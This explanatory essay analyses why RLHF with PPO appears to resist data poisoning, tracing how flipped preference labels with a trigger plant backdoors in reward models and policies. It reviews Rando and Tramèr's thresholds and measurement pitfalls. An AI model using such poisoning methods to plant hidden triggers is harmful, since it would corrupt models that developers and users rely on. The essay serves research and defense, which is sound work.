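# Why RLHF with PPO appears to resist poisoned reward models

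## How a flipped preference label can reach the language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as tone, helpfulness or a sensible refusal. Paid annotators or users supply the judgements, and there are too many for a developer to check every one. This makes RLHF vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone who supplies part of the training data can alter it to change how the finished model behaves.

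One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a trigger, a particular word or phrase, appears in the prompt, and then it switches to behaviour that the attacker wants. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted backdoors by mislabelling preferences. Mislabelling 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt the model that scores responses, but the language model trained on those scores took up the behaviour only at about 5%. The gap could mean that RLHF gives some protection against poisoned labels, or it could result from how researchers have set up their experiments. Telling these explanations apart requires following a label through each stage of training.

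### The training pipeline

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learned to imitate example responses to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

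A reward model trains on these pairs. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score, instead of the next word. In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores them, and the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Human judgement reaches the policy only through the scores, because no person labels anything at this stage.

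Developers now do much more than this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in late 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Rando and Tramèr used the simpler three-stage recipe.

The reward model's training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$ is then

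$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference data:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

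When the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, the loss is close to zero and the pair barely changes the reward model's weights. When it scores below, the loss is large and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The label only determines which response is $y_c$, so flipping it just swaps the two terms in the formula.

Only differences between scores matter here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. An attacker therefore plants a reward margin in the reward model. This margin is the score of the attacker's preferred response minus the score of the alternative when the trigger is present.

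### What PPO maximises, and how

The policy, $\pi$, does not simply chase the highest score. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift. Without a penalty of this kind, the policy could start producing strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

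*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, one update goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts and the current policy writes a response to each. These responses are the rollouts.
2. The reward model scores each finished rollout, and the trainer subtracts the KL penalty token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
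3. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward the policy will collect on average from each point in the response. The reward that actually came in, minus this prediction, is the advantage, $A$. It is positive where the rollout went better than expected.
4. The trainer takes a few gradient steps on the batch, which raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower the probability of those with negative advantage. It then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

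PPO's particular contribution is a brake on the last step. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ within the stated range. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token with positive advantage then gets no further push from a batch once its probability has grown by a fifth. This is not a hard ceiling, since updates to other tokens can carry $\rho$ past the limit, but it does make change gradual. At a fifth per batch, a token that starts with a probability of 1% needs about 22 batches to pass 50%.

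For poisoning, the sampling matters more than the clipping. Ignoring the clip, the expected contribution of a response $y$ to the update is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\; A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$$

The gradient term on the right is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. It is multiplied by the current probability of $y$, so a response that the policy never generates contributes nothing, however high the reward model would score it.

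### The objective's exact solution

It is possible to write down the policy at which this training would end if it ran perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues, like several earlier groups, give it as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the starting policy's probability for each response by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one.

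The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Putting that into the objective for a single prompt cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends this interpretation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

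Comparing two responses to one prompt removes $Z(x)$ altogether:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in score. A rare response can become common if the difference is large relative to $\beta$. A response that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

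The formula describes the endpoint of training. It doesn't include the number of rollouts or updates, and a real run may stop well short of that endpoint. The formula also constrains the policy only on prompts in $D$. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the policy's behaviour on triggered prompts depends on how it generalises from the prompts it was trained on.

### One poisoned pair, start to finish

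Rando and Tramèr assume the attacker is one of the annotators. Each annotator writes a prompt, receives two model-generated responses, and marks one as better. The attacker can put anything into the prompt and can lie about which response is better, but cannot write or edit the responses. The attacker wants the language model to show the planted behaviour whenever the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise, so that nobody notices.

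The planted behaviour in their experiments was compliance with harmful requests, but a harmless one shows the mechanism just as well. Suppose that honest annotators prefer plain prose, and that the attacker wants the model to answer in rhyming verse whenever a prompt contains the word "heliotrope". The attacker asks how to descale a kettle and adds "heliotrope" at the end. The model returns one set of instructions in prose and, by luck, one in verse. An honest annotator would choose the prose. The attacker chooses the verse, which therefore takes the place of $y_c$ in the loss. (Had neither response rhymed, the attacker would have had nothing to choose.)

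The reward model now trains on many honest pairs that favour prose and a few triggered pairs that favour verse. It can fit both sets only if its scores depend on the trigger. If the attack works, verse scores below prose on ordinary prompts and above it on prompts with "heliotrope". With too few poisoned pairs, the reversal may be partial. Prose may still score higher on triggered prompts, but by less, or verse may score higher on only some of them.

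The attacker does nothing further once PPO begins. The reversed preference can affect the policy only if a batch includes a prompt with "heliotrope" and the policy answers it in verse. When both happen, the verse scores higher than the value function predicted, so its advantage is positive and the update makes verse slightly more likely on such prompts. If every rollout on the prompt is in prose, the scores only distinguish better prose from worse, and the reward model's preference for verse has no effect on the update, even if it is strong.

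The developer decides whether the triggered prompts appear in the PPO stage. Rando and Tramèr assume that the prompts used to train the reward model are reused there, as researchers at Anthropic had suggested, and they call this assumption crucial. InstructGPT's data would not have fully met it. Annotators wrote some of the prompts for its reward model, but its PPO prompts came only from users of OpenAI's API, so a trigger that an annotator had typed into a prompt would not have reached the rollouts that way.

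Rando and Tramèr also simplified the attack in their experiments by altering existing data instead of recruiting annotators. They took Anthropic's public set of harmlessness comparisons and, in a random subset, appended the trigger to each prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Other models had generated those responses, so the text that the poisoned reward model scores highly may not resemble anything the policy under attack would generate.

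### Why supervised poisoning is more direct

An attacker who can tamper with the SFT data faces fewer obstacles, because they can write the target text themselves. The poisoned example pairs a triggered prompt with the response the model should learn, in this case a rhymed guide to descaling kettles. The SFT loss is $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$, so each pass over the example moves the weights along $\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)$. The PPO update above contains the same term multiplied by $\pi(y\mid x)$, but the SFT update lacks that factor, so it pushes the model toward the attacker's text even if the model would never have produced it.

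The supervised attack needs little data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, added a trigger phrase to 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data, about 90 examples out of 24,500, and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Before any preference training, the resulting models showed the planted behaviour on over 90% of triggered prompts. Poisoned preferences affect the model indirectly, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes their effect on the learned policy as "less direct and harder to predict" than that of attacks on numerical rewards.

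An experiment can mix the two routes. Rando and Tramèr left their flipped examples in the SFT data "out of simplicity", so their policy had already learned to imitate some of the attacker's preferred responses before PPO began. They add that the attack also works with clean SFT data, but the overlap still makes it harder to tell how much of the final behaviour came through the reward model.

### Where the signal can weaken

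Four things can weaken a flipped label's effect on the final policy. The reward margin may be small because the reward model has only partly learned the reversed preference. There may be few exposures, meaning rollouts on prompts that contain the trigger. The poisoning rate, the share of preference pairs that the attacker has altered, affects both of these when the developer reuses prompts, because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, more poisoned pairs make the reward model more confident and also put more triggered prompts into PPO. The base rate, the probability that the policy produces the rewarded behaviour on a triggered prompt before reinforcement learning starts, may also be low. If it is close to zero, even thousands of exposures may yield no rollout that shows the behaviour. Finally, there may be too few updates for the policy to reach the optimum that the poisoned scores define.

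## The gap between the poisoned reward model and the trained policy

The evidence that PPO resists poisoned labels begins with experiments that Rando and Tramèr published at ICLR 2024. They poisoned one dataset at several rates, trained a reward model on each version, and then trained policies against those reward models.

### The experiment

The policies were LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which Rando and Tramèr first fine-tuned on both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's public preference data. They then used only the harmlessness part, which has 42,537 pairs, to train the reward models and run PPO. They chose the word "SUDO" as the trigger and poisoned between 212 and 4,253 pairs. Their paper gives the smallest poisoning rate as 0.05% in one place, but 212 of 42,537 pairs is 0.5%.

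To save money, the PPO experiments used only 7B reward models, although 13B ones were also trained. The comparison between 7B and 13B policies therefore does not show whether a larger reward model would pass the backdoor on more easily. In the main experiments, PPO made one pass over the prompts.

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models and the policies differently. To test a reward model, they added the trigger to about 2,200 held-out pairs and counted how often the model still scored the harmless response higher. To test a policy, they generated one response to each of 224 test prompts with the trigger and one without, then scored the responses with a 7B reward model trained on unpoisoned data. A lower score with the trigger indicates a backdoor.

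| Poisoning rate | 7B reward model, accuracy on ordinary pairs | 7B reward model, accuracy on triggered pairs | Universal backdoor in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | None |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | None reported |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | None reported |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | None reported |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | None reported |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Appears |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Stronger |

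The 13B policy showed the same pattern. The choice of trigger made little difference to the reward model. Six other strings, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, gave similar curves.

At 50% accuracy, the reward model would prefer the harmful response as often as the harmless one. It agrees with the human label on only about 74% of ordinary pairs, so exactly reversing its preferences would lower its accuracy to about 26% rather than zero. By that measure, the reversal is nearly complete at a 4% poisoning rate but only partial at 0.5%, where the harmful response scores higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs.

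The tenfold gap between 0.5% and 5% thus compares a half-finished change in the reward model with a plainly visible change in the policy. If both have to change almost completely, the required poisoning rates are about 4% and 5%. A gap remains because the policy trained at 4% showed no backdoor, even though its reward model had almost fully reversed. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences, which grew with the poisoning rate.

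### Variations at 3%

Rando and Tramèr used the 3% condition, where the standard attack had failed, to test what might make the backdoor transfer to the trained policy. One idea was that training only on harmlessness might teach the policy to refuse every request. They added the helpfulness data to both the reward model's training and PPO, but the backdoor still did not appear.

Poisoning 3% of the dataset was enough to plant a backdoor for a single topic when the poisoned examples were the most harmful conversations about murder, though the backdoor spread little to other topics. Because 3% of the whole dataset is a much larger share of the conversations about murder, the poisoning rate within that topic was not low. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a lower threshold than it may seem.

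They also simulated an attacker who selects the pairs, on any topic, whose two responses a clean reward model scores furthest apart. At 3% poisoning, this cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random selection, and about as low as random selection at 5%. Yet Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, interpret the original results as showing that this kind of selection did not make poisoning more efficient under PPO. If they are right, the reward model's accuracy alone does not determine whether the policy learns the backdoor. The 5% run also used more triggered prompts in PPO, which might explain the difference. A second pass of PPO at 3% also produced a backdoor, though a weaker one than at 5%.

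### PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

Rando and Tramèr conclude that PPO is "much more robust to poisoning" than reward modelling and SFT-based methods. They cite an earlier attack on SFT by Wan and colleagues that needed only about 100 poisoned examples, though it had a narrower aim, such as making a model speak negatively about a particular person or thing.

In Rando and Tramèr's own comparison, however, PPO was more vulnerable than SFT when both had the same data and goal. They trained 7B models on the 5% and 10% poisoned datasets using SFT alone, and neither developed a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics. PPO at the same rates did produce one. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge this and suggest that PPO generalises the planted behaviour in a way that SFT does not.

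This baseline probably understates what an attacker could do with SFT, because an attacker who tampers with SFT data can write their own responses. Rando and Tramèr could only swap in the rejected responses already in Anthropic's data, some of which may not have been very harmful.

### Tolerance of label noise

Human annotators often disagree about which response is less harmful, so preference data contains many labels that look wrong. RLHF works despite them, and Rando and Tramèr hypothesize that the same tolerance helps the policy resist an attacker's labels.

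Only the reward model is trained directly on the labels, and poisoning 0.5% of them was enough to corrupt it. Any tolerance for wrong labels should have shown up there first, so it probably doesn't explain PPO's apparent resistance.

The attacker's labels also differ from ordinary noise because they all come with the trigger. Suppose annotators pick the harmless response in 75% of pairs of a certain kind. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the harmless response leads by $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ points. Flipping 5% of the labels at random changes the 75% to

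$$0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.725$$

and the lead only shrinks to about 0.97. If all the flipped pairs contain the trigger, the reward model can fit them separately. Its best lead on ordinary prompts stays at 1.10, and on triggered prompts it becomes −1.10, however small the triggered share is. In practice the reward model needs enough triggered pairs to learn the distinction, but it doesn't need them to outnumber the honest ones.

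Pathmanathan and colleagues tested flips with and without a trigger using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Randomly chosen flips with a trigger did much more damage than flips without one, even when the untriggered flips targeted the most influential pairs. Without a trigger, they needed to flip 25% of the data, choosing the most influential pairs, to do as much damage as flipping a random 50%. Models can evidently tolerate a lot of scattered noise and still be vulnerable to a small number of consistent flips.

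Noise might still matter indirectly. In the example above, disagreement among annotators limits the reversed lead to 1.10 points, and unanimous labels would increase it. Noisy data could therefore teach the reward model the preference the attacker wants, but with only a small reward margin. The signal that reaches PPO would then be weak, and cleaner preference data would remove this weakness.

### How greedy decoding can create a threshold

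Rando and Tramèr generated their test responses by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives the same response each time. Chatbots usually sample instead, so they sometimes pick a less probable token, which can change the rest of the response.

Suppose the attacker wants rhyming verse whenever a prompt contains "heliotrope", and that after training, the policy answers such prompts with prose beginning with "First" 80% of the time and verse beginning with "O" the other 20%. Greedy decoding always picks "First", so a test on 224 such prompts would produce no verse, and the policy would look unaffected. Sampling one response per prompt would give about 45 answers in verse. A user who generated five answers to the same question would have a 67% chance of seeing at least one in verse ($1 - 0.8^5$).

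Greedy decoding can also make a gradual change look sudden. If the chance of verse were 2% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 20% at 3%, 40% at 4% and 60% at 5%, greedy decoding would show no verse at poisoning rates up to 4% and verse on every prompt at 5%. Real prompts differ, so the jump would be less clean, but a researcher could still see a threshold even though the underlying probabilities had risen gradually. PPO trains on sampled rollouts, so the policy could be receiving reward for verse during training while the greedy test still showed only prose.

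Greedy decoding can also overstate how often the policy writes verse. If "O" has a probability of 20% and the prose answers divide the rest evenly among eight different openings, each of those has only 10%. Greedy decoding would then produce verse every time, although four out of five sampled answers would be prose.

Work on other safety problems shows that this happens in practice. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested models trained to forget certain information and found that, with every leading method, they leaked some of it under sampling. *Leak@$k$* (2025) also criticizes greedy tests of forgetting for missing such leaks. For harmful requests, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt with a safe greedy response and several harmful sampled ones, and notes that a 1–10% chance of harm can register as zero. *An Empirical Study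 of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that the measured success rate rose with the number of responses per prompt. Much of the increase came between a few samples and a moderate number, so a better test need not use a very large number of samples.

Greedy results can still be adequate for some overall comparisons. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) repeated a set of greedy tests with five sampled responses per prompt. Its main result, about how well an internal harmfulness score predicts successful attacks, hardly changed. But sampling noise could account for about 85% of the apparent disagreement between target models over which prompts succeeded. The average over many prompts was much more reliable than the result for any single prompt.

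None of these papers tests a policy trained on a poisoned reward model, so they cannot show how much behaviour the greedy test missed at 3% or 4%. Rando and Tramèr's published examples give some reason to check. At both 1% and 4%, the 7B policy answered several unrelated harmful prompts with the same sentence, "Please don't do this." A stock refusal like this shows the most likely response but very little about the alternatives. Sampling repeatedly from the same policies would show whether harmful responses were already becoming more common.

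### Clean reward scores and attack success

The choice of score also matters. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) score each response between 0 and 1 according to whether it shows the planted behaviour, and define attack success rate as the average score over the triggered test prompts. Rando and Tramèr instead reported clean reward scores, which have no natural zero and no fixed threshold for counting a response as harmful.

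For a later competition, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in five LLaMA-2 7B models and challenged participants to find the triggers. They poisoned 25% of the data, five times the reported threshold, "to ensure strong backdoors in all models". Adding the right trigger lowered the average clean reward score by 7.6 to 14.9 points, depending on the model, while adding random strings lowered it by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

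Suppose a harmful response scores 8 points below a refusal. A policy that gives harmful responses to 20% of triggered prompts would then lower the average score by only 1.6 points, which is within the range for random strings. A researcher looking at the average might miss the backdoor, even though counting harmful responses would show a 20% success rate. A slight change in the tone of every response could also lower the average by 1.6 points without any of the responses being harmful.

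Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harm in two ways, again on models trained with DPO. GPT-4 rated each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a clean reward model measured the difference between responses with and without the trigger. The following results are for LLaMA-2 7B with poisoned examples chosen at random. Higher numbers mean more harm in every column.

| Training epochs | GPT-4 rating, 4% poison | GPT-4 rating, 5% poison | Clean reward shift, 4% poison | Clean reward shift, 5% poison |
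|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 2.93 | 0.41 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 1.67 | 2.26 |
| 4 | 3.48 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 3.02 | 4.26 |

After two epochs, the clean reward score suggests a threshold between 4% and 5%. GPT-4's ratings rise more evenly, from 1.98 at 1% poison to 2.45 at 4% and 2.93 at 5%. After four or five epochs, the two measures differ on which model is more harmful, though the value 2.93 appears three times in the 5% column, so there may be a copying error. Pathmanathan and colleagues call the measures consistent, which is fair for the broad trend, but they differ at the poison rates where the PPO threshold is supposed to lie.

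Both measures can also mislead when responses make little sense. At 10% poison, Rando and Tramèr's policies sometimes answered harmful prompts without the trigger with only three dots. An empty answer does no harm, so the average score on these prompts could stay high even though the policy had partly stopped working. Their finding that harmlessness on such prompts survived poisoning is true in this limited sense. With the trigger, the 7B policy at 5% poison sometimes repeated the same phrase until it reached the length limit, and the 13B policy sometimes agreed to a request without providing anything.

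Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle. To reduce these failures, they added broken text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses and adjusted the KL penalty and the number of training iterations. They argue that the remaining failures don't undermine their main result, because the policies still maximised the reward. That seems reasonable for showing that a backdoor exists, but it doesn't show how often the trigger gives an attacker a usable answer.

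Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *bi-GRPO*, likewise say that backdoors planted through poisoned reward models can stop a model from refusing but leave its answers incoherent. They measured attack success with two judges, one that counts every response it classifies as unsafe and one that counts only responses that follow the harmful instruction. If a policy agrees to a harmful request but then gives no help, the first judge could count the attack as a success when the second would not.

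### A threshold from single runs

Random choices can affect the result of training, including which pairs the researchers poison and which rollouts the policy samples. Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how large this effect is. Rando and Tramèr mention no repeats, so for each policy size, the threshold between 4% and 5% may rest on one run at each rate.

Some results suggest that the variation could matter. The 13B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 29.5% at 3% poison and 31.4% at 4%, so the larger attack appeared slightly less effective. The five competition models had the same architecture, data and poisoning rate, yet the largest trigger effect was almost double the smallest. But each model had a different trigger, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

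The number of test prompts is less of a concern. If none of 224 greedy responses shows the planted behaviour, the true share across similar prompts is probably below about 1.3%. More prompts would make that figure more precise but would not show whether a second policy trained at 4% would turn out the same way.

The backdoor appeared at 5% in both the 7B and the 13B policy, which is a partial replication. But both learned from 7B reward models, and if they shared the same one, any peculiarity in it would have affected both policies. Rando and Tramèr tested nothing between 4% and 5%, so their results, taken at face value, place the threshold between about 1,700 and 2,130 flipped pairs.

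The responses in the preference data came from other models, so Rando and Tramèr could not easily tailor the attack to the model they were training. They acknowledge that the attack might behave differently in a complete training run that collects new preferences as it goes, and that their results assume nobody checks the labels.

### How later papers restated the figure

Rando and Tramèr's web summary gives the threshold as at least 5% for a universal backdoor and about 3% for one limited to a single topic. Later papers report the threshold less carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues' abstract says PPO needs at least 4% poisoned data, but their introduction gives the earlier finding as 3–4% and their results section gives it as 4–5%. All three figures remain in the version published the following year, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025).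 The lower figures may come from the single-topic attack, or from the 4% that Rando and Tramèr mention when describing the reward model's accuracy.

*GREAT* (2025), a paper on triggers based on emotional language, groups Rando and Tramèr's experiment with other attacks and says that as little as 1–5% of poisoned data is enough to steer a model. At 1%, Rando and Tramèr had changed the reward model but reported no backdoor in the policy. These different figures all trace back to the same set of PPO runs, so they are not separate estimates of PPO's resistance.

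## Reward-model size and the strength of the poisoned signal

In Rando and Tramèr's threshold experiments, every policy learned from a 7B reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes training 8B and 14B policies with a much larger 72B reward model. Perhaps a small reward model learns the backdoor too weakly to pass it on, and a larger one would close the gap between reward model and policy. This would be true only if smaller reward models learn a weaker reversed preference from the same poisoned pairs, and if this weakness is what stops the policy from learning the backdoor.

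### What ranking accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed test set in which the better response gets the higher score. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin between the two scores. It is also a poor guide to PPO if the policy's own responses look different from those in the test set.

Two hypothetical reward models, A and B, are both poisoned to favour verse when a prompt contains "heliotrope". On ordinary prompts, both score a good answer about 2 points above a bad one. On triggered test pairs, both score verse above prose every time, so their accuracy is identical. But A scores verse 0.2 points higher than prose, while B scores it 2 points higher.

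Suppose the policy initially answers 1% of triggered prompts in verse, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of verse by $e^{0.2/0.25} \approx 2.2$ under A and by $e^{2/0.25} \approx 2{,}981$ under B. Training to the optimum would therefore produce verse on about 2% of triggered prompts under A and 97% under B.

With a weaker KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$, even A's small margin would bring verse above 99% at the optimum, but training would take longer to get there. With plain gradient steps and no KL penalty, the log-odds of verse rise at a rate proportional to the margin, so A needs ten times as many updates as B for the same increase. In a run of fixed length, the backdoor could therefore appear with B but not with A.

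Rescaling all the scores by the same factor would not help A much, because its margin on triggered prompts is small relative to its scores on ordinary ones. Rescaling the scores separately for each prompt could help. GRPO, a relative of PPO, usually does this by taking the difference between each response's score and the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, then dividing it by the spread of scores in that group.

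Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made a similar comparison with real models and no poison. They treated one strong reward model's scores as the ground truth, then moved those scores closer together without changing any ranking. This produced a perfectly accurate reward model that barely separated good responses from bad ones. They trained 2.8B policies against it and against ordinary reward models, using RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than several models that ranked only about 60–66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

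Razin and colleagues explain this by reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the policy is likely to write. If the policy writes verse with probability $p$, and verse always scores $m$ points above prose, the variance is

$$p(1-p)\,m^2$$

A's variance is thus a hundredth of B's. The variance is also small when verse is rare, however large the margin.

In their experiments, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training reward after one pass over the prompts. Accuracy on fixed pairs correlated at −0.93 with that rise, partly because the comparison included the perfectly accurate but weak model. The training reward is the relevant measure for poisoning because an attacker wants the policy to follow the poisoned scores, whether or not they match anyone's real preferences.

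Razin and colleagues also prove that low variance slows learning. The minimum time for the reward to rise by a given amount scales as the variance to the power $-1/3$. However, their bound uses the average variance over all training prompts, so it would not show whether a poisoned reward model separates responses well on ordinary prompts but poorly on the few triggered ones.

### Scores on the policy's own text

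The source of the preference pairs can also weaken the signal, even if the reward model stays the same size. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on responses from a public dataset and another on responses from the policy.

| Source of training pairs | Accuracy on public pairs | Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
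| The policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

The reward model trained on public data did better on the public pairs but separated the policy's own responses less well. Rando and Tramèr's reward models resemble this one because they were trained on Anthropic's data, in which the responses came from models other than the policy. Their policies had first learned to imitate responses from the same data, which may have reduced the mismatch between the policies' responses and the training data. But Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned the policy on the reward model's training data.

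Rando and Tramèr tested their poisoned reward models only on the Anthropic pairs. A 7B reward model could have reversed its preferences on those pairs and still given similar scores to the harmful and harmless responses that the policy generated during PPO. Scoring a sample of rollouts with the trigger present would show whether this happened.

### Poisoned reward models of different sizes

The table compares Rando and Tramèr's 7B reward models with the 13B ones they never used for PPO. It gives accuracy on triggered pairs, so a lower figure means a more complete reversal.

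| Poisoning rate | 7B reward model | 13B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

At most poisoning rates, the two sizes are about equally vulnerable. With about 2,200 test pairs, the 2.6-point difference at 0.5% poisoning is less than twice its standard error of about 1.5 points. The difference at 3% is too large to come from the choice of test pairs, but could come from chance differences between two training runs. Rando and Tramèr see no clear effect of size and call for tests on larger models.

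An experiment could still test whether a policy trained against the 13B reward model would pick up the backdoor at a lower poisoning rate. It might, because that reward model had reversed about as far at 3% as the 7B model had at 4–5%. But poisoning the most harmful 3% of pairs reversed a 7B reward model just as far, and by Pathmanathan and colleagues' account that did not help the attack on the policy.

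The two sizes may also differ in margin in a way that accuracy does not show. Rando and Tramèr plotted the margins with and without the trigger, but they normalised both axes, so the plots do not give the margins in points, which are needed for a comparison with the KL penalty.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned reward models without a trigger, by adding preference pairs that favour positive or negative mentions of a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. They suggested that a smaller model might miss a pattern found in only a small part of the data, so they compared FLAN-T5 XL, which has 3 billion parameters, with the much smaller FLAN-T5 Large. The paper gives the smaller model's size as 330 million parameters in one place and 770 million in another. The second figure matches the usual size of T5 Large.

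The table shows how often each reward model scored a response with the attacker's message above the response that people had originally preferred.

| Dataset and intended sentiment | FLAN-T5 XL | FLAN-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness data, positive | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| Anthropic helpfulness data, negative | 80.4% | 53.8% |
| Reddit answers, positive | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Reddit answers, negative | 88.5% | 87.8% |

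The smaller model learned the attacker's preference as well as the larger one in three of the four cases and much less well in the fourth. It also had somewhat less control over sentiment. On the Reddit data with a positive target, the larger model preferred a good response without the target to a negative mention in 60.8% of pairs, compared with 47.6% for the smaller one. These figures varied widely between targets, so the difference is uncertain.

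Reward-model size also did not consistently have a larger or smaller effect than the amount of poison. On the Reddit data, cutting the added pairs from 3,500 to 2,000 lowered the larger model's average from 89.8% to 78.7%, while the smaller model with all 3,500 pairs averaged 90.2%. On the Anthropic data, halving the added pairs lowered the average only from 87.8% to 86.2%, but using the smaller model lowered it to 73.6%.

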